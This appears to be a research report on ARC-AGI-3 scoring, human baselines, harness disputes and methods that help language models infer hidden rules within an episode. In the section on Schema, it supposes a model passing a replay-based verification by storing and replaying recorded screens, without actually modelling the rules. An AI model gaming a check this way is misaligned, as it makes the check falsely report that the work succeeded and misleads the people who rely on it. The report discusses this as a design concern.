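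Evidence from ARC is mixed. *Continual-ARC* (2026) trains on some ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and tests on 100 others. Harnesses that stored what the model had learned without changing its weights produced no measurable gain on the held-out puzzles. DAgger, which trains the weights on an expert's corrections, raised the number solved to between 47 and 52. Without training, the same model, Qwen, had solved 31 in a simple set-up and 18 in the harness. Part of the gain came from learning to use the harness, but the improvement over 31 suggests that the model also learned something about the puzzles.

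The learned behaviour may not generalise far. The programs that generate these puzzles build all 400 rules from the same 160 basic operations, so a held-out puzzle only combines those operations in a new way. A similar limit appeared in XLand-MiniGrid when the test used types of goal that were missing from training. In the regression result, "all" also means all tasks in a single family, where each task is a list of eight numbers.

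Practice on similar tasks does not by itself invalidate a score. People bring years of experience with games and physical objects to ARC-AGI-3, and nobody counts that as cheating. The disagreement is about what a high score can predict. It can be used to predict how a model will handle more games of this type, however the model trained, but predicting how it will handle an unfamiliar office program requires evidence that the skill transfers.

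To test transfer, researchers could train a model densely on one family of tasks, then compare it with the untrained version on families that share as little as possible with the first. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) uses this kind of split, training a language model on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack and testing it on others, such as Mastermind and mazes, which have different rules, observations and winning strategies. Outsiders can test a finished commercial model on new families, but they generally can't compare it with a version that skipped the dense training.

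## How well do language models infer hidden rules and goals?

The best language models scored about 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3's private games in March 2026, and one of them scored 100% in November. Both figures are averages of RHAE (Relative Human Action Efficiency), which compares the number of actions a model took with the number people took. They do not measure the share of games won.

### How RHAE works

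Each level gets its own score. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the model finishes it in $a$ actions, the level score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A level that the model doesn't finish scores zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between them.

Because the ratio is squared, a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that takes three times as many scores 11%. A plain ratio would give 50% for twice the actions, which the ARC Prize Foundation thought too generous to separate near-human play from wasteful play.

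The game score is a weighted average of the level scores. Level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on, because the first level is a tutorial that a player can sometimes win by luck. Suppose a game has five levels, so that the weights add up to 15. A model matches the human baseline on levels 1 and 2, needs twice as many actions on level 3, and gets no further. Its score is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.25}{15} = \frac{3.75}{15} = 25\%.$$

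If it had matched people on level 3 as well, it would have scored 6/15, or 40%. The total score is the average over all games.

The first cap, the 1.15 in the formula, limits the credit for beating people. Without it, a model that found a two-action exploit in a 20-action level would score a hundred times the normal amount for that level. The second cap limits the game score to the weight of the finished levels, so a model that finishes three of five levels scores at most 40%, however well it plays them.

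The Foundation's text gives the highest possible level score as 115%, but its formula squares the 1.15, which gives 132%. If the maximum is 115%, a model that earns it on the first four of five levels can use about 20% more actions than people on the last level and still get 100% for the game. If the maximum is 132%, the model can use about 68% more. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a perfect score as matching people on every level, but with either maximum a model can score 100% without doing so.

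### The human baseline

The baselines come from members of the public who played at a test centre in San Francisco. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game solved. Players got the same short prompt as the models, and nobody told them that the games were a test for AI. They had one attempt at each game, though they could restart the level they were on. Staff asked them to wrap up each game after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

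For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. Until April 2026 it was the second-best player's count. ARC Prize changed it after finding a level where an early choice, made before players had enough information to choose well, determined how short the solution could be. A lucky player could therefore set a baseline that nobody else could reach by reasoning. ARC Prize also raised the cap on level scores from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level would no longer ruin the score of an otherwise excellent game. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

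People who gave up don't affect the baseline, and many did. The Foundation released 342 recorded attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten players finished r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI estimated from the recordings that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. An average person would probably score lower on the private games, which are harder for people too.

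The claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 therefore means that at least two people solved each game, which was a condition for including it. A forum commenter, momom2, called the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the measure that gave the result they wanted. The complaint is fair for the human figure but not for the AI figure, because a model at 0.5% was far below the average tester as well as the median successful one. momom2 also objected that the metric is nearly binary, but the formula gives partial credit for slow play.

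Differences in time pressure also make action counts hard to compare. The human players earned money for each game solved in a limited time, so they had a reason to save minutes but little reason to save moves, though some did restart a level they had worked out to finish it in fewer moves. A language model has no clock in the game and can think for thousands of words before pressing a key. Using fewer actions than people is still an achievement in learning from little experience, but some of the difference may come from the time pressure on the human players.

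### Scores during 2026

The table shows results for the semi-private games, the 55 hidden games that the Foundation uses to test commercial models. The harness is the software that passes observations to a model and controls what the model remembers. The "standard" harness is the same for every model, and the "provider adapter" uses memory features that the model's developer built.

| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
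|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Three other models tested at the launch in March scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. The last three standard scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results that the Foundation announced on December 4. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running table, lists only one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and doesn't name the harness. Its scores for GPT-6 and Gemini 4 Argon match their adapter scores, so its 97.7% for Fable 5.2 is almost certainly an adapter score too.

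GPT-6 Astra, which came eight weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the RHAE score on hidden games from 7.8% to 62.7%. RHAE makes jumps like this look larger than the change in play behind them. A model that goes from taking four times as many actions as humans to matching them rises from 6% to 100% on a level, and the levels it reaches for the first time count most. Still, the rise must come mostly from the model, because the standard harness was much the same in July and September.

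Smaller systems also did well in the Foundation's Kaggle competition, where entries run without internet access on limited hardware. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs, which had also built the 2025 preview winner, StochasticGoose, won with 72.56%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. It ran a shrunken version of an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, for nine hours on a single graphics card. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table, because competitors built their systems for ARC-AGI-3. The competition's $700,000 grand prize is still unclaimed.

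### Which harness is fair?

In July, OpenAI reviewed some of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at puzzle games to understand why it did so badly, and found two problems with the standard harness. First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but not the thinking that led to them, so it had to work the game out again each turn.

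The second problem was that the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so if each cell takes one character, the conversation could hold at most about 42 screens. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of one public game, vc33. On a level like that, the harness could drop the first moves before the model made the last.

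OpenAI then ran the model through OpenAI's own interface with two settings changed. One kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, which are the easier set, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens (the pieces of text that a model writes). OpenAI reports only the combined result, so we can't tell how much each setting contributed. The new score was still below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

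OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures a model together with its settings, and that both its training and its customers use these two settings. The human testers weren't allowed a notepad, but they did remember why they had made their last move.

The ARC Prize Foundation argues that the standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, so a difference in scores reflects a difference between models. The model gets everything it needs to solve the game and has to decide what to write down, which the Foundation thinks a future general intelligence should be able to do. Outsiders also can't see what is in the reasoning that provider features save. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, part of the dispute was over whether the Foundation had been using an older type of interface that lacked features available elsewhere. If it had, the shared interface didn't suit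 every model equally well.

By September the Foundation had decided to publish both scores. Its runs of GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games, at six settings for how much the model reasons, are the best evidence on what the harness changes:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
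| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning before each move hardly matters with the adapter but matters a great deal with the standard harness, presumably because the model then has to reconstruct its understanding every time. Oddly, "none" beats "low" by 18 points, possibly because a model that doesn't reason in private has to think in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. At the low setting, it would do some of its thinking in private reasoning, which the harness discards.

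The bottom row also suggests that retained reasoning explains only part of the gain. The adapter raised that model's score by more than 60 points, even though the model does no private reasoning and so should have little to retain. The better handling of long histories probably explains much of that increase.

The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 (roughly $340 per game), compared with about $26,000 for the best standard run. The Foundation paid its human testers around $13 per attempted game, before bonuses.

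*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score to an adapter that gave the model access to its own earlier work. This is partly right. The model scored 37 points lower without the adapter, and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, led with the higher score and said that the model "saturates" the test. But the adapter could help only if the model's earlier work was good, and a similar set-up had taken GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3%, even on easier games.

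The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 with the adapters, 100% to 97.7%, but loses to it on the standard harness, 70.3% to 81.2%. Gemini 4 Argon's score drops by almost half on the standard harness. The standard score therefore depends both on working out the game and on writing notes good enough to continue from once everything else is lost. The adapter score is better evidence of whether a model can infer hidden rules and goals, because the adapters remove a limit that has little to do with inference. The standard score is more useful for judging how a model will perform in software that wasn't built for it.

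### Three ways to misread a game

Scores below 1% give little information about what went wrong. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026) covers 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. It found three common patterns.

The most common failure was that the model noticed what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth it had seen another key dip the container in paint. It never worked out that it had to turn the container the right way and then dip it to reproduce a target pattern. In another game, cn04, it found the correct move (rotate a shape, then place it) at step 23, but by step 60 it was pursuing a measure of progress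 that didn't exist.

**The model took the game for one it already knew.** Explanations in the replays mention Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and others. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as Breakout, and used its actions to test ideas that make sense only in Breakout. The games were designed to resemble nothing familiar, so a prior that favors familiar games puts most of its probability on wrong hypotheses.

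Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character. Level 2 required pushing shapes into matching places, but the model tried to fill each target by clicking on it and never completed the level. It scored 2.04% on the game, and it couldn't have scored much higher by completing only the first of seven levels, which carries 1/28 of the weight.

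The third pattern is the most interesting for test designers. Finishing a level is the game's only clear evidence about the goal, and here the model took it as confirmation of a false rule. A careful learner would have asked which other theories also predicted the win, since early levels are deliberately easy and many theories predict success on them.

The two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a theory, ruled out alternatives without evidence, and held on to it. GPT-5.5 produced more ideas, often including the right one, but didn't rule out the others even when it had the evidence to do so. In ar25, a game about reflections, it named the mirror effect and then went on considering Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Both errors lead to a score near zero.

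The Foundation doesn't say how often each pattern occurred, only that the first was dominant. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the default tests, so the researchers studied it in a separate mode that prompted it to explain itself, which may have changed how it played. Both models played under the standard harness, so some apparent failures to commit could have happened because the model had lost the reasoning behind its earlier conclusion. The replays don't show which failures had this cause.

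### What changed in the later models

In July, Claude Opus 5 scored nearly four times as much as the previous record holder. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the Foundation attributed this to stronger logical reasoning. The model rewrote tasks in algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections by itself. It also solved five games that no model had solved before.

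GPT-6 Astra took this further by keeping notes in a compact shorthand that it made up for each game. The notes recorded where objects were, which rules governed them and what to do next. One note in the game wa30 reads "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. In s5i5, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists changes to two mechanisms in order.

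Notes like these avoid the most common failure from the spring. A rule such as "this control lengthens that arm" lets the model predict what the next press will do, plan with that prediction, and notice if it is wrong. The notes are also short, which matters under the standard harness, where they are most of what the model has. But the Foundation chose these examples from its replays and didn't test the model without the shorthand. It's plausible either that the notation helped or that a model just writes this way once it has understood the game.

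In its adapter run at the highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, the Foundation had predicted that AI would need far more exploration than people even on games it could solve. This was true of brute-force search, but frontier language models made almost no progress until they understood a game's mechanics, and then played about as efficiently as people or better.

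This pattern supports the view that the high scores come from inferring the rules, since blind search uses many actions. It doesn't rule out that the models were trained on many similar games, which testing on private games can't reveal.

### Other evidence from 2026

ARC-AGI-2 makes a useful comparison because its puzzles also hide a rule, but the solver finds it from given examples instead of by acting. The Foundation's running table has scores for both tests:

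| Model | Date listed (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2 | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| GPT-6 | September 2 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 28 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | October 17 | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 81.7% | 2.6% |

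Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, are two points apart on ARC-AGI-2 and 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. Being good at finding a rule in given examples evidently doesn't make a model good at finding one by experiment. Part of the gap may come from harnesses, which the table doesn't label, and part from dense training on ARC-AGI-2-style puzzles. Only a handful of models in the table have near-perfect results. Several others released in the autumn scored below 6%, about the same as the best model in early July.

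Commercial video games are weaker evidence. To cast doubt on the 7.8%, OpenAI pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed using only the screen image, beaten a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, and got through the first stages of the puzzle game Baba Is You. But a model can learn the rules and goal of Pokémon from the many things people have written about it, so finishing the game mostly tests planning and persistence. Slay the Spire 2 is a better test because it came out after the model's training data ended, although it is a sequel to a well-known game.

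A harness can also make up for a weaker model on the public games. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reached about 99% with models that scored poorly by themselves, by having them write each game's rules as a program (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

OpenAI reports a much smaller gain on ordinary computer work than on ARC-AGI-3. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks in everyday programs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% in about half the time. On ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. OSWorld states the goal and uses familiar programs, so it needs less of the ability that ARC-AGI-3 measures. The difference in gains suggests that ARC-AGI-3 scores may not predict how useful a model is for ordinary computer work.

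### What a perfect score covers

A model that scores near 100% on the semi-private games can work out the rules and the goal of a small unfamiliar game, with its weights fixed, in no more moves than a successful human player. In March 2026 no model could do this. The Foundation designed the test to expose a gap between people and AI, and it accepts that the gap the test measured has closed. But it still says, as it did at the launch, that saturating the test would not prove that general intelligence had arrived.

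The ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and one observation can rule out a theory for good. This removes a difficulty found in other tasks with hidden rules, where the evidence can be noisy. Mastering the games therefore wouldn't show that a model can solve a task like the version of the lever puzzle in which even the right lever sometimes fails.

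The games are also closed-ended. Every level has a winning condition, and the game signals when the player has met it, so a player who has guessed the goal wrong can eventually tell because the level doesn't end. A new employee trying to work out what the boss wants gets no such signal. Nothing in the games changes while the player thinks, either.

The Foundation is now working on ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal reports it wants to launch in the first quarter of 2027. The new benchmark is meant to test invention, using tasks that can't be solved by applying known ideas. It may be harder, but it isn't clear that it will involve noisy evidence or a goal that nobody confirms.

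## How can language models be helped to adapt within an episode?

A language model's weights don't change during an episode, so developers have two ways to help it adapt. They can improve the harness, for example by letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and a summary of old steps, or train the model beforehand on tasks that reward learning from experience.

### Writing the rules as a program

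Schema is the harness that reached about 99% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in July 2026. In *Schema* (2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain how it works and report newer results. A model normally keeps its discoveries as notes in ordinary language, which may be vague and which nobody can run to see whether they are right. With Schema, the model writes the game's rules as a program and keeps it in a folder that outlasts the conversation. It works in a loop:

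1. **Find the objects.** The model writes code that turns the grid of coloured cells into objects with positions and properties. The code also stores anything the model needs to remember because the screen doesn't show it.
2. **Write the rules.** The model adds code for what each action does, so that the program can predict the next screen.
3. **Test the rules against the history.** The harness replays every recorded action through the program and lists the steps it predicted wrongly.
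4. **Plan inside the program.** The model chooses a target, such as finishing the level or reaching a situation that would test a doubtful rule. A search procedure then tries out sequences of actions in the program, which costs no moves in the real game.
5. **Act and revise.** The harness plays the plan one action at a time and compares each result with the prediction. At the first mismatch, it cancels the rest of the plan and the model revises the program.

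On the third level of ls20, the program predicted that an orange key would stay orange, but the key turned blue. In the replay, the program matched 138 of the 139 recorded steps. After the model added the missing rule, the program matched all 139, and a search through 795 distinct situations found a 15-step solution.

Formally, the program is a function

$$(\hat{o}_{t+1}, z_{t+1}) = P(z_t, o_t, a_t),$$

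where $o_t$ is the screen, $a_t$ is the action, $z_t$ is what the program remembers and $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ is the predicted next screen. It passes the replay test if the prediction agrees with the real result at every recorded step. This strictness suits a game without chance, but not a noisy environment. If the right lever opened the door only 90% of the time, a program that always predicted an open door would soon fail, even though it had identified the right lever.

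A program could also pass the test just by storing the recorded screens and playing them back. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* tests a similar method, with a prompt that forbids the model from loading real observations into its program. In Schema, planning and step-by-step checking give some protection against this, since a stored record can't predict a situation that hasn't come up yet.

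The table shows RHAE on the 25 public games. The coding agents are Claude Code and Codex, programming tools that let a model keep notes and run code.

| Model | Coding agent | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |

The same four set-ups scored between 1.2% and 20.2% in the benchmark's official harness, which has no such tools, so much of the improvement comes from ordinary notes and code. With Schema, Fable 5 finished every game and used 57% as many actions as the human baseline.

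These games are public, so the designers could study them while building the harness. The models probably hadn't seen the full set, because their training data ended by February 2026 and the benchmark came out in March. Zeng and colleagues also tested Schema on two very different benchmarks.

DiG-bench consists of text games in which the screen is a short string of symbols, and both the rules and the winning condition are hidden. In one game, the model asks whether strings of its choice satisfy a secret rule. It then classifies new strings and loses a life for each mistake. GPT-6 Astra with a basic harness won 11 of the 21 public games at medium reasoning effort, 16 at high and 19 at maximum. With the Schema harness, it won 19, 20 and 21, and it lost 34 lives at medium effort, compared with 96 with the basic harness. Schema therefore helped most when the model did less reasoning of its own.

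MazeBench is a world of 256 connected rooms with 100 gems to collect. In one 36-hour run with Schema, GPT-6 Astra collected 33 gems, compared with a median of 29 for the top 50 human players. After 20,673 actions it had 30 gems, while the same model in Codex had 23. Early in the run, Schema's program gained a rule that a player on ice slides until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, after the software had compressed the conversation at least 20 times, the model used this rule to plan a 38-action route through a new ice maze, and every step went as predicted.

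To find out which parts of Schema matter, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time. They used Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that take people the most actions:

| Version | RHAE |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% |
| No replay test | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Rules in prose instead of code | 58.8% |
| No checking while acting | 52.4% |

Every removal hurt performance, although the differences between the weaker versions may be partly luck, since scores on these games vary a lot from run to run. On the second level of ls20, the version without checking assumed that the player could use each refuelling station repeatedly, but each works only once. It continued for 42 actions after the first wrong prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of this version's actions came after a wrong prediction in the same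 plan.

### Searching the full history

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler harness. After every action, it adds the model's plan, the action and the resulting screen to a text file and never deletes anything. The model searches this file with code when it needs something. It can therefore look up details that seemed irrelevant at the time, whereas writing a summary would require it to decide early which details matter.

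An earlier harness from Duke University, where Fox and colleagues work, used the same idea. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, it let a model run Python code to extract information from its past actions, and the model solved the three games that were public at the time in about as many actions as people needed.

Fox and colleagues tested the same coding agent with and without PRO-LONG's log, allowing 500 actions per game. The log raised GPT-5.5's average score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 24.0% to 41.2%. Across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5, the average gain was 18 percentage points.

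The log helped more when the model had more ways to search it. GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% when it could only open and read files, 27.2% when it could also search for text patterns, and 38.3% when it could also run Python. The ability to write files added just 2.9 points. Deleting the model's own notes after every turn made almost no difference when it had the log, but lowered the score by about four points when it didn't.

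The gains were largest on games where the current screen omits much of what a player needs. In m0r0, a maze game in which the player steers two blocks, the model scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. In sb26 and cd82, where the screen shows most of what a player needs, both versions did well.

The models often wrote simulators of the games without being told to. Fable 5, for example, wrote a script that replayed its recorded actions through its own version of a game and compared the results with the log, much as Schema's replay test does. This suggests that a strong model with a complete record and the ability to run code needs little further guidance. Schema still scored slightly higher (84.4% against 82.1% under a 500-action limit) but used 4.2 times as many tokens.

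Both of those figures use the better of two runs for each game, so they are higher than a typical single-run score. The effect can be large. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% in single runs, but reached 60.1% when Fox and colleagues kept the best of five. With a limit of 2,000 actions, Fable 5 with PRO-LONG scored 94.6% in a single run and 97.4% with some games repeated. The 99% for the July version of Schema also comes from the better of two attempts.

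Fox and colleagues also used NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent. The model had five attempts at the same dungeon and kept its log from one attempt to the next. Each attempt was scored by the estimated chance that a human player in the same position would win. GPT-5.6's best score in five attempts averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. The log helped only a little in the first attempt, when there was little to look up. Because NetHack's rules are widely known, the experiment tests learning from mistakes and remembering a particular dungeon more than discovering rules.

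Small models can also use code in this way. ARC Prize gave the first milestone award in its 2026 Kaggle contest to The Duck, a system from Tufa Labs in which a small open model plays by writing and running Python. Frieder's entry, described in *No Silver Bullets*, keeps separate files of confirmed and rejected hypotheses. Such files might have helped GPT-5.5 in the spring, when it kept returning to theories that its evidence had already ruled out. Frieder's entry scored high on the public leaderboard, but that score doesn't show how much the files contributed.

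### A separate model for working out the rules

Chen and colleagues combine a harness with training in their method for text games. An "actor" plays the game, thinking briefly before each action. Every six steps, a "thinker" reads the whole history and writes a summary of progress, a guess at the hidden rules behind recent failures, and a new plan, which the actor then reads. In ALFWorld, for example, "Nothing happened" may mean that the agent is standing too far away, and the thinker is meant to suggest this before the actor repeats the same action.

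Thoughts are hard to score directly, so Chen and colleagues trained the thinker by scoring the actor's progress after each thought. They put the game into a state where a weak model had already spent several steps without solving the problem, then had the thinker write several alternative thoughts. A frozen actor continued from each one, and the thought received a reward of 1 if the actor made progress and 0 if it didn't. Each run contained only one trainable thought, because training became unstable when several thoughts shared a reward.

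The resulting thinker, a model with seven billion weights, raised the average scores of two small actors by 14 and 19 points out of 100 on five sets of text games. On the two sets the thinker had trained on, the actor LLaMA3-8B improved from 32.2 to 63.5 and from 20.3 to 55.4. These gains are weak evidence of inference during the episode, since the thinker could have learned rules such as "stand in front of the object" during training. On the other three sets, the same actor gained nearly 10 points on average, which is better evidence that the thinker can work out unfamiliar rules.

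### Training across several attempts

Another option is to train the acting model itself, using the RL² approach of rewarding a whole series of attempts at one task. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, by Lin, Zhu and colleagues, does this with open Qwen3 models, using a method called ORBIT. The model gets three attempts at each task and keeps the full text of the earlier ones. Each successful attempt earns one point, regardless of the game's own scoring, so games with large scores don't dominate training.

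The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model play the same task several times from the beginning and compares the total scores. Suppose the model plays four runs of three attempts each and succeeds 0, 1, 1 and 2 times. The average is 1, so training makes the choices in the last run more likely and those in the first run less likely. A run in which the model uses its first attempt to gather information and then succeeds twice therefore scores higher than one in which it succeeds once by luck.

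Lin and colleagues measure learning by regret, which is the gap between the model and a player that already knows the task:

$$\text{Reg}_T(M) = T\,J^*(M) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{e=1}^{T} G^{(e)}\right].$$

Here $T$ is the number of attempts at task $M$, $J^*(M)$ is the best average score possible in one attempt, and $G^{(e)}$ is the model's score in attempt $e$. If an informed player wins every time, and the model loses its first attempt and wins the next two, the model's regret is 1.

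The training games were Minesweeper, Wordle, Hangman, Blackjack and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a hidden tendency. The test games were Maze and Mastermind. Each attempt at Mastermind allowed only three guesses, so a model that didn't use information from its earlier attempts would rarely find the code.

After training, a model with 14 billion weights matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the two unseen games, Mastermind and Maze, and clearly beat models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Larger Qwen models gained more than smaller ones. Mastermind resembles Wordle, one of the training games, because in both the player guesses a hidden sequence and uses structured feedback to narrow it down. Maze has no such close relative among the training games, so success there is better evidence of a general skill. Both test games are also well known, and a model that knows how Mastermind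 works has to discover only the code, whereas games like those in ARC-AGI-3 hide much more.

Two other 2025 methods have similar aims. LaMer, from *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, also trains across attempts, but its gains came in harder versions of its training games. PAPRIKA collects many playthroughs and trains the model to prefer the better ones. Lin and colleagues note that PAPRIKA succeeded in only 2% of Mastermind games. This doesn't show that ORBIT's training method is better, because the results also depend on the model and the number of guesses allowed.

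### Gathering information and using it

A trained model may still fail to adapt because it didn't collect the right information or because it didn't use the information it had. The final score doesn't distinguish between these failures, so *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of text games to tell them apart.

In one of them, the model plays ten rounds of guessing a whole number from 1 to 1,000. The prompt doesn't mention that the answer is always either 137 or 793. The ten rounds are attempts within one episode, and the pair of numbers is the hidden rule. In the first round, the sensible strategy is binary search, which takes about nine guesses. By the tenth, a model that has noticed the pattern can guess one of the two numbers immediately. In Mittal and colleagues' example, the number of guesses falls from nine to one, which takes some luck because a player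 who knows both numbers still needs two guesses about half the time.

The researchers separate the two skills by changing players in the middle of an episode. Agent A plays the first $K$ rounds. Agent B then receives A's full history and plays the rest, and its total reward in those later rounds is $R_{\text{tail}}(A \to B)$. With a third role, $C$, that stays the same in both comparisons, they define

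$$\text{ExploreGain}_C(B \text{ vs. } A) = R_{\text{tail}}(B \to C) - R_{\text{tail}}(A \to C),$$

$$\text{ExploitGain}_C(B \text{ vs. } A) = R_{\text{tail}}(C \to B) - R_{\text{tail}}(C \to A).$$

The agent in role $C$ is either A or B itself, and the researchers report both versions.

Suppose A always uses binary search and B switches to the recurring numbers once it has seen them. Both find the answer in every early round, so their histories are about equally useful and the explore gain is near zero. The exploit gain is large because only B acts on the pattern. In a lever game, the problem could instead be exploration. An agent that pulls the same lever in every round gives its successor almost no useful information, however capable the successor is. Wang and colleagues made a similar distinction in Alchemy by giving an agent the ideal observer's belief, but the LatentGym method doesn't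 need an ideal observer.

Mittal and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well behind the best models of late 2026, could fail to use even simple patterns. Sometimes they didn't look for a pattern, or noticed one but didn't use it reliably. When the prompt described the pattern, they could rely on it so heavily that they played the individual rounds worse.

Training on whole sequences with GRPO, much as in ORBIT, made models better at both gathering and using information. The gains carried over to new patterns and to games not seen in training. Models transferred more reliably when they were trained with only a success or failure signal after each round than when they were told the correct answer. This may be because a model that always receives the answer has less need to learn to find it.

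### Learning from rewards or copying?

The simplest way to help a model adapt without further training is to show it its past attempts and their rewards, then let it try again. Scores often rise, but the model may not be using the rewards. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* by changing only the rewards.

The study used two sets of programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests the program passes, and ScienceWorld, a text game about simple experiments. Qwen-3.5-9B had 50 attempts at each programming problem and 10 at each ScienceWorld task, and it saw up to ten earlier attempts before each new one. The rewards were correct in one version. In the others, they were flipped so that the worst attempt appeared best, replaced with random values, or left out.

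All four versions beat a model with no history, and their scores rose in much the same way. Flipped rewards led to slightly lower scores than correct ones on the programming problems, so the model did use the rewards, but it kept most of the gain even when they were completely misleading.

In a second test, six models saw the same five past programs for each problem, with correct, random or flipped rewards. Of 360 combinations of model and problem, 213 showed no gain from the history. The other 147 did, but correct rewards beat both random and flipped ones in only 14 of them.

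The figure of 14 probably understates the role of rewards. If rewards had no effect and scores never tied, the version with correct rewards would still score highest in about 49 of the 147 combinations that improved, or a third. Ties were therefore probably common, perhaps because the model solved some problems in every version, and a tie gives little evidence about whether rewards matter.

A third test measured copying directly. Without any history, 16.3% of Qwen's programs happened to match one of ten stored programs. When the model saw those ten without rewards, the share rose to 34.3%, and it repeated the worst stored program 3.1% of the time and the best one 1.8% of the time. Adding the correct rewards changed these last two figures to 2.5% and 3.0%. Rewards therefore shifted copying toward better programs, but this effect was estimated to be only about 14% as large as the effect of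 showing the program at all. Scrambled or corrupted attempts helped as much as real ones if they came from a relevant task.

Kwon and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly imitating what they saw, and warn that a memory full of failures may lead a model to repeat them. Their conclusion is a good reason to doubt that a rising score shows learning from reward. But the programming problems include a description of what the program should do, so a model can often judge an earlier attempt by reading it, and the reward adds little. When the goal is hidden, the reward may be the only evidence of what it is. The recurrent networks that Wang and colleagues trained on lever problems fell to chance performance without the reward.

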